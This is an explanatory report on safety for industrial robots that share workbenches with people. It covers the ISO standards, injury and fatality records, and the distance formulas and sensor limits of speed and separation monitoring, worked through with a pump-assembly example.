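# Industrial robots that share a workbench with people: where conventional safety measures fall short and what has been proposed instead

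## How industrial robots are kept from injuring people

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that welds, paints, packs, lifts parts or drives screws in a factory. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), one half of the international safety standard for these machines, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes. The Unimate, an early model first shown in 1961, moved die castings for General Motors. It followed a stored list of step-by-step commands, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an introduction to the standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Conventional robots still work in much the same way.

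The arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. A controller supplies the power and computes the motion. A programmer teaches the robot positions with a handheld device called a teach pendant. The tool, or end-effector, is attached at the wrist and may be a gripper, a welding torch or a screwdriver. A firm called an integrator then builds the robot into a cell with a table, clamps, perhaps a conveyor, and the safeguards the task needs. Some factories do this themselves.

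Industrial robots are dangerous partly because they move with a lot of energy. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, describes fast or powerful movements through a space that extends well beyond the robot's base. Robots are also dangerous because, by default, they do not sense people. The controller tracks the arm's joints and reads a few signals about the work, such as whether a clamp has closed. Unless somebody adds a sensor that detects people and connects it to a stop, the arm follows the same path even when someone's forearm is in the way.

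Watching a robot for a while does little to help people predict its movements. OSHA explains that the motion is predictable only while the parts and surroundings stay the same. Some movements in a complex program happen rarely, and one program can call another that runs at a different speed. In one accident described in the manual, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it triggered the signal to resume, and the arm continued along its path and struck the worker.

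### One bench, three ways of sharing it

A worker and a robot arm might share a bench where they assemble small water pumps. The arm fetches a 4 kg cast housing from a tray, sets it in a clamp and drives six screws into the cover. The worker presses a rubber seal into its groove and threads a cable through the housing. These tasks are hard for a robot because soft parts tend to lie differently each time.

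The worker and the arm can share this bench in different ways. In coexistence, the worker fits seals at one end while the arm drives screws at the other, into housings that the worker finished earlier. They can also take turns on one housing. The worker fits the seal, and the arm moves in only after the worker has pulled back. Or they can work on the same housing at the same time. The arm drives screws on the left while the worker holds the seal flat and guides the cable on the right, with both hands perhaps 20 cm from the moving screwdriver.

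The literature does not name these arrangements consistently. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, reserves "cooperation" for people and robots with a shared goal and independent tasks. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same word for a shared area that the person and robot never work in at the same time. In this report, a collaborative application is a robot task designed so that a person and a moving robot can be in the same space at the same time. A cobot is a robot arm built for such applications, usually light, slow and limited in force.

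In a 2024 European survey cited by EU-OSHA, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. But in most current applications, EU-OSHA says, citing the International Federation of Robotics, people and robots work independently or one after the other. This is often sensible. OSHA suggests asking whether the person and the robot need to share a workstation at all, and whether they need to work on the same piece simultaneously. If not, keeping them apart has few drawbacks.

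### Assessing the risk and choosing a measure

Safety work starts with a risk assessment, the documented process of listing hazards, judging how severe and how likely each one is, and choosing measures against them. For the pump bench, the integrator and the factory's staff would go through every task that brings someone near the arm, including minor ones like clearing a jammed screw or changing the overhead lamp. For each task, they would identify what could hit, trap, cut or burn the person.

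Two identical robot arms need separate risk assessments because their surroundings may differ. One may stand beside a wall that a person could be crushed against, and the other beside a walkway. The risk also depends as much on the load as on the arm. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

The measures then come in a fixed order of preference, which ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) sets out:

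1. Remove the hazard by design, or substitute something less hazardous. On the bench this could mean a shroud over the screwdriver bit and rounded edges on the gripper.
2. Guard against what remains, either by keeping people away from the hazard or by bringing it to a safe state before they reach it.
3. Warn, train and equip people, with signs, instructions and protective gear.

The manufacturer and the integrator have most of the responsibility for design and guarding, and the employer is involved mainly at the last step. It makes sense to put guarding before training, since a shroud still protects workers who have forgotten their training.

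Most of the technology is for guarding. A fence keeps people out, while a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, stops the robot when something breaks a beam. This automatic halt is called a protective stop, and work can resume in an orderly way afterwards. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button when something has gone wrong.

Other measures let a person get closer to the robot. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stays powered but stands still while someone is in the shared space, and the control system checks that it does not move. With hand guiding, the worker steers the arm through a control device, and the arm stops when the worker lets go. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it can always halt before a person reaches it. The smallest gap allowed at a given speed is called the protective separation distance.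 Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body. Only PFL is meant for a person and a robot that move independently and may touch.

### Safety functions and performance levels

A light curtain protects people only if the electronics behind it work. Engineers therefore describe the protective job as a safety function, meaning a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The German accident insurers' guide to the relevant control standard, DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), lists what a designer must write down for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the time allowed, the reliability required and the conditions for a restart. For the pump bench, an entry might require the arm to stop within 0.3 seconds when a hand crosses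 the light curtain, and to restart only after the hand has gone and the worker has pressed reset.

A performance level (PL) grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e. Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The last column converts them for a bench that runs two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year.

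| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 to 25 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 25 to 83 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 to 250 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 250 to 2,500 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 to 25,000 years |

A factory with 250 such benches, each with one safety function at the weak end of level d, should expect about one dangerous failure a year. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the fault. The grade covers only reliability. A level e scanner can be expected to run for thousands of years without a dangerous failure, but it can still miss a person if it is aimed at the wrong patch of floor.

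### The standards

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The 2011 edition required performance level d, with a redundant architecture, for nearly all safety functions. It left much of the detail on collaboration to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016. In its introduction, ISO acknowledges that robot safety has traditionally meant excluding people while the robot is active, and that many operations needing human intervention therefore often cannot be automated. The specification offered four methods for sharing a space: safety-rated monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring (SSM), and power and force limiting (PFL).

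A revised ISO 10218 followed in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It absorbed most of the 2016 specification and has carried legal weight under EU machinery law since September 2026. Much of the revision spells out what the old edition implied. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group, explains in Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* that the 2011 text of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than twenty.

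The new standards have also largely dropped the blanket requirement for performance level d. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, describes a table that sets a default level for each safety function, such as c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop. A designer can depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment.

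The revision also sorts robots into two classes. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. It must meet all three limits by construction, without help from safety functions. All other robots are Class II.

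A Class I robot needs only level b for its safety functions. If the robot's level b stop and the gripper's level c stop form one chain, the table method in the control standard gives the chain level b at most. An integrator with a riskier task then has to add reliability elsewhere. The pump bench would probably need a Class II arm anyway, because at 250 mm/s a housing takes at least four seconds to arrive from a tray one metre away.

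The 2025 revision of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* no longer treats the monitored stop as a collaborative capability. It lists "monitored-standstill" among the safety functions, and its section on capabilities for collaborative applications covers only hand guiding, SSM and PFL. Ferraro and colleagues interpret the revision the same way. The change seems sound, since a robot can only hold a part in place while it is stopped. OSHA had already described the monitored stop as something to combine with the other methods and never to use alone. However, EU-OSHA still presents monitored standstill as a method of collaborative working.

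ISO has also dropped the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation", and now holds that only an application can be collaborative. The distinction matters because, as Gleirscher and colleagues observe, the process, the tool or the load is often more dangerous than the robot itself. For example, a gentle arm can still injure someone if it is holding a bare blade.

### Rules, and three ways they can fail

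The technical measures above are all rule-based. People set the limits in advance, and the control system checks them without judging the situation. A rule can still involve a lot of calculation. Under SSM, the permitted gap may change from moment to moment with the robot's speed, but the formula is the same for a hand holding a seal as for a colleague who has tripped. People judge the hazards earlier, in the risk assessment, where they use their knowledge that, for example, a hot bolt is more dangerous than a box of tissues to set the numerical limits.

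Fixed limits have the advantage that an engineer can test them, measure their response time and assign them a failure rate. It is much less clear how to do that for software that interprets a scene, and DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 control standard contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

People who argue that conventional safety measures fall short can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The simplest is that the measure does not prevent the injury, for example because the light curtain has a gap at the side or because the arm pins a finger against the housing before the force sensor reacts.

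A safety measure can also prevent injury only by preventing collaboration. If a scanner at the pump bench halts the arm whenever the worker's hands come within half a metre of the housing, the screwdriver won't hit the worker's fingers, but the worker and the robot can't work on a pump at the same time. Gleirscher and colleagues reported in 2020 that manufacturers found too little guidance in the standards and were falling back on barriers, or on having people and robots work at different times, which cancelled many of the benefits they had bought the cobots for. Losing collaboration is not a failure if the task needs only coexistence.

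Finally, a safety measure can work as intended and still leave workers exposed to other harms. An arm that limits the force of contact can still hand a worker a part that is too hot to hold, or set a pace that leaves the worker with sore wrists and no say over when to pause. In EU-OSHA's survey data, cobots are associated with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more working alone, though this does not show that cobots are the cause. ISO's 2016 specification lists stress, fatigue and lack of concentration among the factors that a designer must consider. But the typical safety functions in EU-OSHA's guide respond to motion, distance and contact, so a worker's fatigue does not trigger them.

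## What injury records show about robots at work

Accident records give a patchy picture of where conventional safety measures fail to prevent injuries, because most of the records were never meant for studying robots. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, an article from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, reports that US injury data lack a standard code for robots. Researchers instead search short accident descriptions for words like "robot", so their counts depend on how each description was worded.

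### Deaths and severe injuries

Robot-related deaths at work are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne, who works at NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. He then read each match to check that a robot was involved in the death.

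Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths (83%). In 32 cases the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often during small jobs. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the kind of maintenance, 12 involve unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The true share of maintenance deaths may be higher. Descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, and Layne thinks the increase could be partly because the later descriptions have more detail. German accident data show a similar pattern. *Industrierobotik* (Umbreit, 2021), a talk by an expert from the insurer for the wood and metal industries, reports that more than three quarters of accidents at robot installations between 2010 and 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault.

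Layne believes his total is too low, partly because he did not search for words such as "manipulator". The Association for Advancing Automation's *How Does the Accident in Germany Affect Industrial Robot Safety* instead gives about one US death a year, based on OSHA's statistics. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* gives at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's figure is the most trustworthy of the three because he explains his method and checked every case. But most of his cases seem to involve traditional industrial robots, so they provide very little evidence about cobots.

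OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024 under the keyword "robot". Nine were fatal, including one death from natural causes. The search also returns cases where the robot's role is unclear, such as a worker who died while lubricating machine rollers.

Severe nonfatal injuries follow a slightly different pattern. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied the reports that US employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission, and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

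The finger amputations matter for a shared bench because hands are the part of the body closest to the tool. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities, since a sensor that reliably detects an approaching person may still miss a fingertip. Their data can't show how often cobots bump into people, because a bruise from a slow arm doesn't send anyone to hospital and so employers don't have to report it.

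### How the accidents happen

In one of the best-known cases, Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, went to check a malfunctioning robot in 1981. According to Hackaday, unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada went over the fence instead. He then reportedly switched the robot on by accident, and its arm killed him (IFLScience, *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*). Hackaday adds that his colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off. Both accounts are popular retellings, so the details are less certain than in cases with an official investigation.

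In a similar US case, the safeguard also left gaps. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* (1984) covers the death of a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience, whom a Unimate robot pinned against a pole. According to the CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, a safety rail protected two sides of the robot's working area. The rail's gate had an interlock, a switch that detects when someone opens the gate. The operator probably went over, under or around the rail instead, perhaps to clean scrap metal off the floor. His training had warned him against going in, but co-workers had seen him do it before.

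In several more recent deaths, the robot had stopped and then started again:

- **Alabama, 2016.** An assembly line stopped, and Regina Elsea, aged 20, entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports OSHA's finding that the company lacked procedures to stop machinery from starting up during maintenance. The usual procedure is lockout, in which workers switch off the power and secure the switch, often with their own padlock.
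- **United States, 2018.** A 63-year-old worker entered a cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to see whether the repair had worked. The worker watched three robots complete two full cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down and pushed the worker's head onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the skull. This account comes from OSHA's summary, as reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*.
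- **United States, 2024.** An 18-year-old worker went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. A co-worker who did not know that anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the sequence.

In 2024 the stop worked and the weak point was the restart, so a more reliable stop would not have saved the worker. Umbreit's two rules for restarts are that the reset button must be out of reach from inside the danger zone and that the person pressing it must have a clear view of that zone. Lockout would also have protected the 2016 and 2024 victims.

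Lockout would not have solved the problem in the 2018 case, because the worker needed to see the robot move. A test mode like the one Umbreit describes would have been a better fit. It limits the arm to 250 mm/s and lets it move only while someone holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the robot. It is unclear from OSHA's summary whether the cell had such a mode. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to collaboration, since the worker had a good reason to be near a moving robot.

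Sensors that run the process can also be dangerous. In Nebraska in 1999, a worker's foot tripped a light sensor, which brought a robotic platform down on his head, according to NIOSH.

### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio claims

The largest set of robot injury records comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, screened 2,399 insurance claims and identified 1,076 that involved robots. These include many minor injuries missing from the other US studies. About 85% of the claims covered only medical care, with at most seven days off work. The state insurer covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers, but many very large employers insure themselves, so some of the biggest users of robots may not be included.

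Reviewers in the study classified 75.7% of claims as involving "robotic arms for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. This does not show that cobots cause most robot injuries, because the reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and counted a case as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding.

Conventional robots do all of these jobs behind fences, so a worker who cut a hand while loading parts for a fenced welding robot could count as a collaborative case. The study period is also a problem, because Suresh and colleagues date the safety standards for collaborative arms to 2012 and 2016, more than halfway through it.

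The study's other categories give a sense of how little the reviewers could tell from the descriptions:

| Feature of the claim | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative, as coded | 815 | 34 | 227 |
| Robot in a cage | 150 | 336 | 590 |
| Robot under power | 522 | 202 | 352 |

Only 336 claims definitely involved an uncaged robot, so in at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims, the robot was or might have been in a cage. In at least 202 of all the claims, the robot had no power.

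The 75.7% figure suggests that most injuries happen in jobs where people handle parts or otherwise work with the robot's process, and few happen around robots that run on their own. But it can't show how many of the robots were cobots, or whether sharing a space with a robot is more dangerous than working beside a fenced one.

Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee numbers and so could not calculate injury rates. A smaller factory workforce would also reduce claims. But if Ohio's factories were adding robots during these years, claims per robot fell even faster than the total.

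### The missing denominator

DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) gives between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year in Germany from 2005 to 2012. An accident is notifiable if it keeps someone off work for more than three days. The number of installed robots grew from 126,000 to about 162,000 over the same period, so there were roughly one to three accidents a year per 1,000 robots. The rate for robots alone would be lower, because the accident count includes gantries and other handling machines. Between 3 and 15 accidents a year were serious enough to lead to accident benefits, for example after the loss of a limb or a death.

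The rate seems to have fallen since then. *Improvements in robot application safety*, a post by the cobot manufacturer Universal Robots, draws on German figures and gives 0.43 accidents per 1,000 robots in 2020, with an average improvement of 6–7% a year. However, factory shutdowns in 2020 left robots idle, which may have lowered that year's rate.

The yearly figures are also less precise than they look. According to DGUV's *Arbeitsunfallgeschehen 2024* (2025), an annual report on accidents at work, insurers for private industry analyse only about 6.7% of notifiable accidents, those involving people born on the 10th or 11th of a month, and scale up the result. Universal Robots cites 169 robot accidents for 2018. If the insurers used the same method that year, that figure is based on about 11 cases, and chance could easily shift it by 30% in either direction. The long decline is probably real,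 but changes from one year to the next mean little.

Accidents per robot is the wrong measure for shared work because it ignores how long people are within the robot's reach. A fenced robot might have someone within reach for ten minutes in a shift, for instance while they clear a jam. For a robot at a shared bench, it might be six hours, which is 36 times as long. If both robots had the same number of accidents per year, the shared robot's accident rate per hour of exposure would be 1/36 of the fenced robot's. Even with ten times as many accidents, its hourly rate would be lower, although more workers would be injured.

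To compare cobots fairly with fenced robots, researchers would need to know how many hours people spend within reach of each type while it is moving, and how many injuries happen during those hours. None of the accident figures above include these hours or separate cobots from fenced robots.

A good safety record at a few sites can't make up for gaps in the injury records. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 shared benches, each with the average German accident rate for 2020, it should expect one notifiable accident every 2.3 years and has a 65% chance of getting through any given year without one. If its benches had three times that accident rate, it would still have about a 28% chance of a year without one.

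### Which failures the records can show

The records clearly show failure in the first sense, where a measure does not prevent an injury. People have died after climbing over fences or going around gates, or while standing in cells that a colleague restarted. But these are mostly failures of conventional guarding around conventional robots, and they often happened when normal production had been disrupted. They are not evidence that SSM or PFL fails to protect a worker's hands during ordinary shared assembly. They also can't show how often guarding works, because injury records don't include the accidents it prevents.

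Still, the pattern is relevant to collaborative applications, because screws will jam at the pump bench too, and the worker will reach in to free them.

Accident records can't show whether a safety measure prevents injuries only by preventing people and robots from working together, because a workbench that is useless for joint work can still have a perfect safety record.

The Ohio claims offer some evidence for the third sense, in which a measure guards against the wrong harm. About a fifth of them (222) were for overexertion and similar strain, and these made up 27% of the total cost. Some came from repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts, which a protective stop does not prevent. But Suresh and colleagues did not compare these jobs with the same jobs done without a robot, and they cite a German study that linked robots to a 4% drop in the physical intensity of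 work. The claims are even less informative about stress. Only 8 of the 1,516 diagnoses were in the main category for mental and behavioural disorders, and a worker who feels rushed by the robot but is not injured has no injury to claim for.

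## Keeping a distance: fixed zones and speed and separation monitoring

An engineer can calculate how much shared work a distance-based safety measure rules out, although injury records can't show this. Light curtains, laser scanners and speed and separation monitoring (SSM) must all allow for a person's movement during the time a robot takes to stop.

### Sizing a fixed zone

Suppose a light curtain runs along the front of the pump bench. If the curtain is too close to the arm, a hand that reaches in gets there before the arm has stopped. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard for positioning safeguards, therefore requires a minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard zone, the space where the machine could injure someone. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula, which in slightly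 simplified notation is:

S = K × T + D + Z

- **K** is the speed at which the person approaches. It is 2 m/s for a hand or arm and 1.6 m/s for someone walking.
- **T** is the total response time, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine has stopped, plus a tolerance. An engineer who measures it has to use the slowest of ten measurements.
- **D** is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. Since 2024, engineers have had to consider reaching over, through and under the light field, according to Controls, Drives & Automation, and the largest value counts.
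- **Z** covers whatever else could make the distance too short, such as measurement errors or brakes that weaken.

In the earlier example, the arm had to stop within 0.3 seconds of a hand crossing the curtain. At 2 m/s, the hand travels 60 cm in that time. Because this is more than 50 cm, the standard allows the engineer to use 1.6 m/s instead, as long as the final distance is at least 50 cm. The hand then travels 48 cm. If a hand can also get 10 cm through the curtain before the curtain reacts, the curtain has to be at least 58 cm from the hazard zone, before any further supplement is added. The worker has to reach through the curtain to touch the pump, and each reach stops the arm.

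A light curtain can't detect someone who is already past it. If a person can get completely inside the protected space, ISO requires extra measures against an unexpected restart, like the one that killed the 18-year-old worker in 2024.

A laser scanner can keep detecting people after they have entered. It sweeps a beam through a flat, usually horizontal, plane and reacts to anything inside a field the integrator has defined. The data sheet for one safety scanner, SICK's MICS3-CBAZ40EN1, gives a response time of 95 milliseconds, in which a walking person covers about 15 cm. It also lists a supplement of 65 mm for the protective field.

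A fixed zone has to be large enough for the most dangerous moment of the robot's cycle, when the arm is moving fast and stretched out towards the person. It stays that size even when the arm is moving slowly or working at the far end of the bench. *KoARob* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif), a University of Augsburg project on camera-based safety, describes light barriers as very reliable but wasteful, because the robot has to stop when a worker enters the cell even if the worker is in no danger.

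Integrators can reduce the waste by using several zones. The SICK scanner can store 128 fields and monitor up to eight at once, so the robot might slow down when someone enters an outer field and stop only when they enter an inner one.

### A distance that depends on speed

SSM extends this idea by using the robot's speed to calculate the permitted distance. ISO's positioning standard uses the name "speed and separation control" and includes changing the robot's path as well as its speed. External observer systems built into the cell usually measure the distance, rather than the robot itself, according to *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016).

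The main attraction is that the robot can work faster when nobody is near. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the robot otherwise typically runs at one constant speed, set for the worst collision possible at that workplace.

To understand the formula for the protective separation distance, suppose the robot moves towards a person at speed v while the person walks towards it at speed v_h. The sensor and controller take time T to react before the brakes act. The robot then slows at a constant rate a and stops after a further v/a seconds.

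1. The person walks during both the reaction and the braking, and covers v_h × (T + v/a).
2. The robot continues at full speed during the reaction, and covers v × T.
3. The robot covers another v²/(2a) while braking. Doubling the speed makes this term four times as long.
4. An allowance C covers any part of the body that is closer to the robot than the sensor can tell, such as an outstretched hand.
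5. Two more allowances, Z_d and Z_r, cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Adding these up gives:

S = v_h × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

The robot's position error is typically about 0.1 mm, so *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats it as negligible. The error in the person's position can be much larger, for example because the scanner has a low resolution.

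Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a realistic set of values for a UR10e, a common cobot. The walking speed is 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.15 seconds and the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s². A single allowance of 0.25 m covers the last three terms. With these values, the formula gives the following distances, in metres:

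| Robot speed (m/s) | Person's travel | Robot's travel while reacting | Robot's braking distance | Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.87 |

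At 1 m/s, the person's walking accounts for 0.88 m of the 1.48 m, and the robot's movement for only 0.35 m. The 2024 positioning standard gives the same 0.35 m. For a moving hazard, it adds a term to the fixed-zone formula, and this term also allows for the possibility that the robot is still speeding up when the sensor detects someone.

### How much shared work is left

In practice, the controller uses the formula in reverse. It measures the distance d to the person and calculates how fast the robot may approach:

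v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

At a bench, 0.6 m is a normal distance between a person and a robot. At that distance, the formula allows the robot to move at about 0.13 m/s. Fetching a housing from a tray one metre away would take more than seven seconds, compared with about one second at 1 m/s. The robot must stand still when the person is closer than 0.49 m.

Because the worker's hands would be only 20 cm from the screwdriver, the arm could never drive a screw while the worker held the seal flat.

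The formula limits only the robot's speed towards the person, so a retreating arm may move faster. This doesn't help much at the pump bench, because the screwdriver has to move towards the worker's hands. It also makes no difference in an installation that stops the robot whenever someone is in the inner field.

Better hardware would help when the person is 0.6 m away. Braking twice as hard would let the robot move at 0.22 m/s, halving the reaction time would allow 0.30 m/s, and doing both would allow 0.52 m/s. But even both together would not let the arm move when the person is 20 cm away, because the 25 cm allowance alone is longer than the gap. Even with no allowance, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 24 cm during the original reaction time, before braking starts.

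SSM works as intended here, but it prevents the injury only by ruling out simultaneous work on the pump. SSM interferes less with other ways of sharing a bench. If the worker prepares housings 1.5 m away from the arm, the arm can run at 1 m/s all day. The worker and the arm can also take turns, but the worker has to step away from the bench, not just pull their hands back.

Parma and colleagues also tested how much work a robot gets done under standard SSM. They simulated 15,000 seconds of a pick-and-place task, in which a robot repeatedly moves things from one place to another, using a person's recorded movements. The robot averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, about one every six minutes. Two controllers that predicted the closest approach and could also steer the arm off its path completed 789 and 994 laps.

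These figures are probably not typical of a factory. The result depends heavily on how often the recorded person was near the robot, and someone who visited the bench once an hour would have reduced the lap count very little. The count of 41 laps is also lower than expected from the robot's speed. The controller with 789 laps ran at 81% of its planned speed, so a robot at 15% should have completed roughly 146. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than its size. Montonen, Marstio and Malm (2021), in *Dynamic Safety System for Safe Collaboration with Industrial Robots*, describe the same problem of robots having to either move slowly all the time or stand still for unnecessarily long periods.

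### What the sensors miss

The calculation is only as accurate as the measured distance. Safety scanners often sit close to the floor. In Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators*, Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an installation where laser scanners monitor the operators at ankle level. This height works well for detecting someone who walks up to the robot. But the scanner covers only a thin horizontal slice of the room, far below the worker's hands, so its reading doesn't change when the worker puts a hand under the screwdriver.

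The integrator therefore has to assume that the worker's arms are stretched out towards the robot. If the allowance were 0.85 m, roughly the reach of an arm, instead of 0.25 m, and the other values were unchanged, the robot would have to stand still whenever the worker's legs were within 1.09 m. It could move at 1 m/s only if they were at least 2.08 m away. At these distances, the worker would be too far from the bench to assemble a pump.

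If an integrator keeps the smaller allowance, the measure might not prevent the injury. With the worker's legs 0.6 m away, the robot could still approach at 0.13 m/s, even with a hand already touching it.

Raising the scanner to bench height would make it react to housings, tools and the arm itself as well as to people. *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), from the German manufacturing and automation research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports on a 2024 survey of 203 European industry experts. In more than one in five of the free-text answers, respondents asked for AI-enabled sensors that can tell people from objects.

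Another option is to monitor the area from above with a 3D camera or scanner. DGUV describes an example with a cylindrical detection zone around an industrial robot. The zone has to end above the floor, or the sensor would treat the floor as an obstacle. It also needs some clearance from its surroundings because of measurement tolerances. This leaves a gap at the bottom, and DGUV warns that there is always some risk if the gap is more than 200 mm high.

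An integrator can set the SICK scanner's resolution, roughly the size of the smallest object it will reliably detect, to between 30 and 200 mm. Neighbouring measurements are 0.39° apart, which is about 7 mm at a distance of 1 m and 27 mm at 4 m. A fingertip is narrower than 30 mm, so even the finest setting doesn't guarantee that the scanner will detect one. This is a serious limitation for shared assembly, because many of the severe injuries in the US reports were finger amputations.

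The last problem is occlusion, when something blocks the sensor's view. A worker who leans over the bench hides their own hands from a camera behind them. The robot arm can hide them too, especially when it is close to them. A safety system therefore has to distinguish a blocked view from an empty one. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes a check for blocked views added to a NIST system that tracked people with several laser scanners. The cautious response is to treat any hidden space as occupied, but this would often stop the robot at a crowded bench.

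Using more cameras makes it easier to locate a worker's body, but not reliably enough for hands. Bermuth and colleagues pointed five stereo cameras at a worker sorting returned parcels beside a robot. They compared three AI methods for locating 13 points on the body, such as wrists and knees, using 1,100 labelled images of ten people. The best method placed 99.4% of the points within half a metre of their true position, so none of the three could reliably locate every joint even to within that distance.

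The researchers then merged the results of the three methods, and the error was at most 30 cm for every point and at most 25 cm for every wrist. When they instead required all three methods to agree, 21.4% of the images would have triggered a stop. Bermuth and colleagues conclude that AI-based detection can work for safety. The results are encouraging for keeping a robot away from someone's head or torso, but less so for the pump bench, because an error of 25 cm is larger than the gap between the worker's hands and the screwdriver, and the fingers extend well beyond the wrist.

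### Fitting the zone to the people around it

In a 2025 survey by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus, 75% of the German integrators who took part said that safety standards limit what cobots can achieve. They most often named ISO/TS 15066 (45.8%), the specification that introduced the SSM formula. Of the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective. These figures come from Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a Fraunhofer IPA study that shares an author with the survey.

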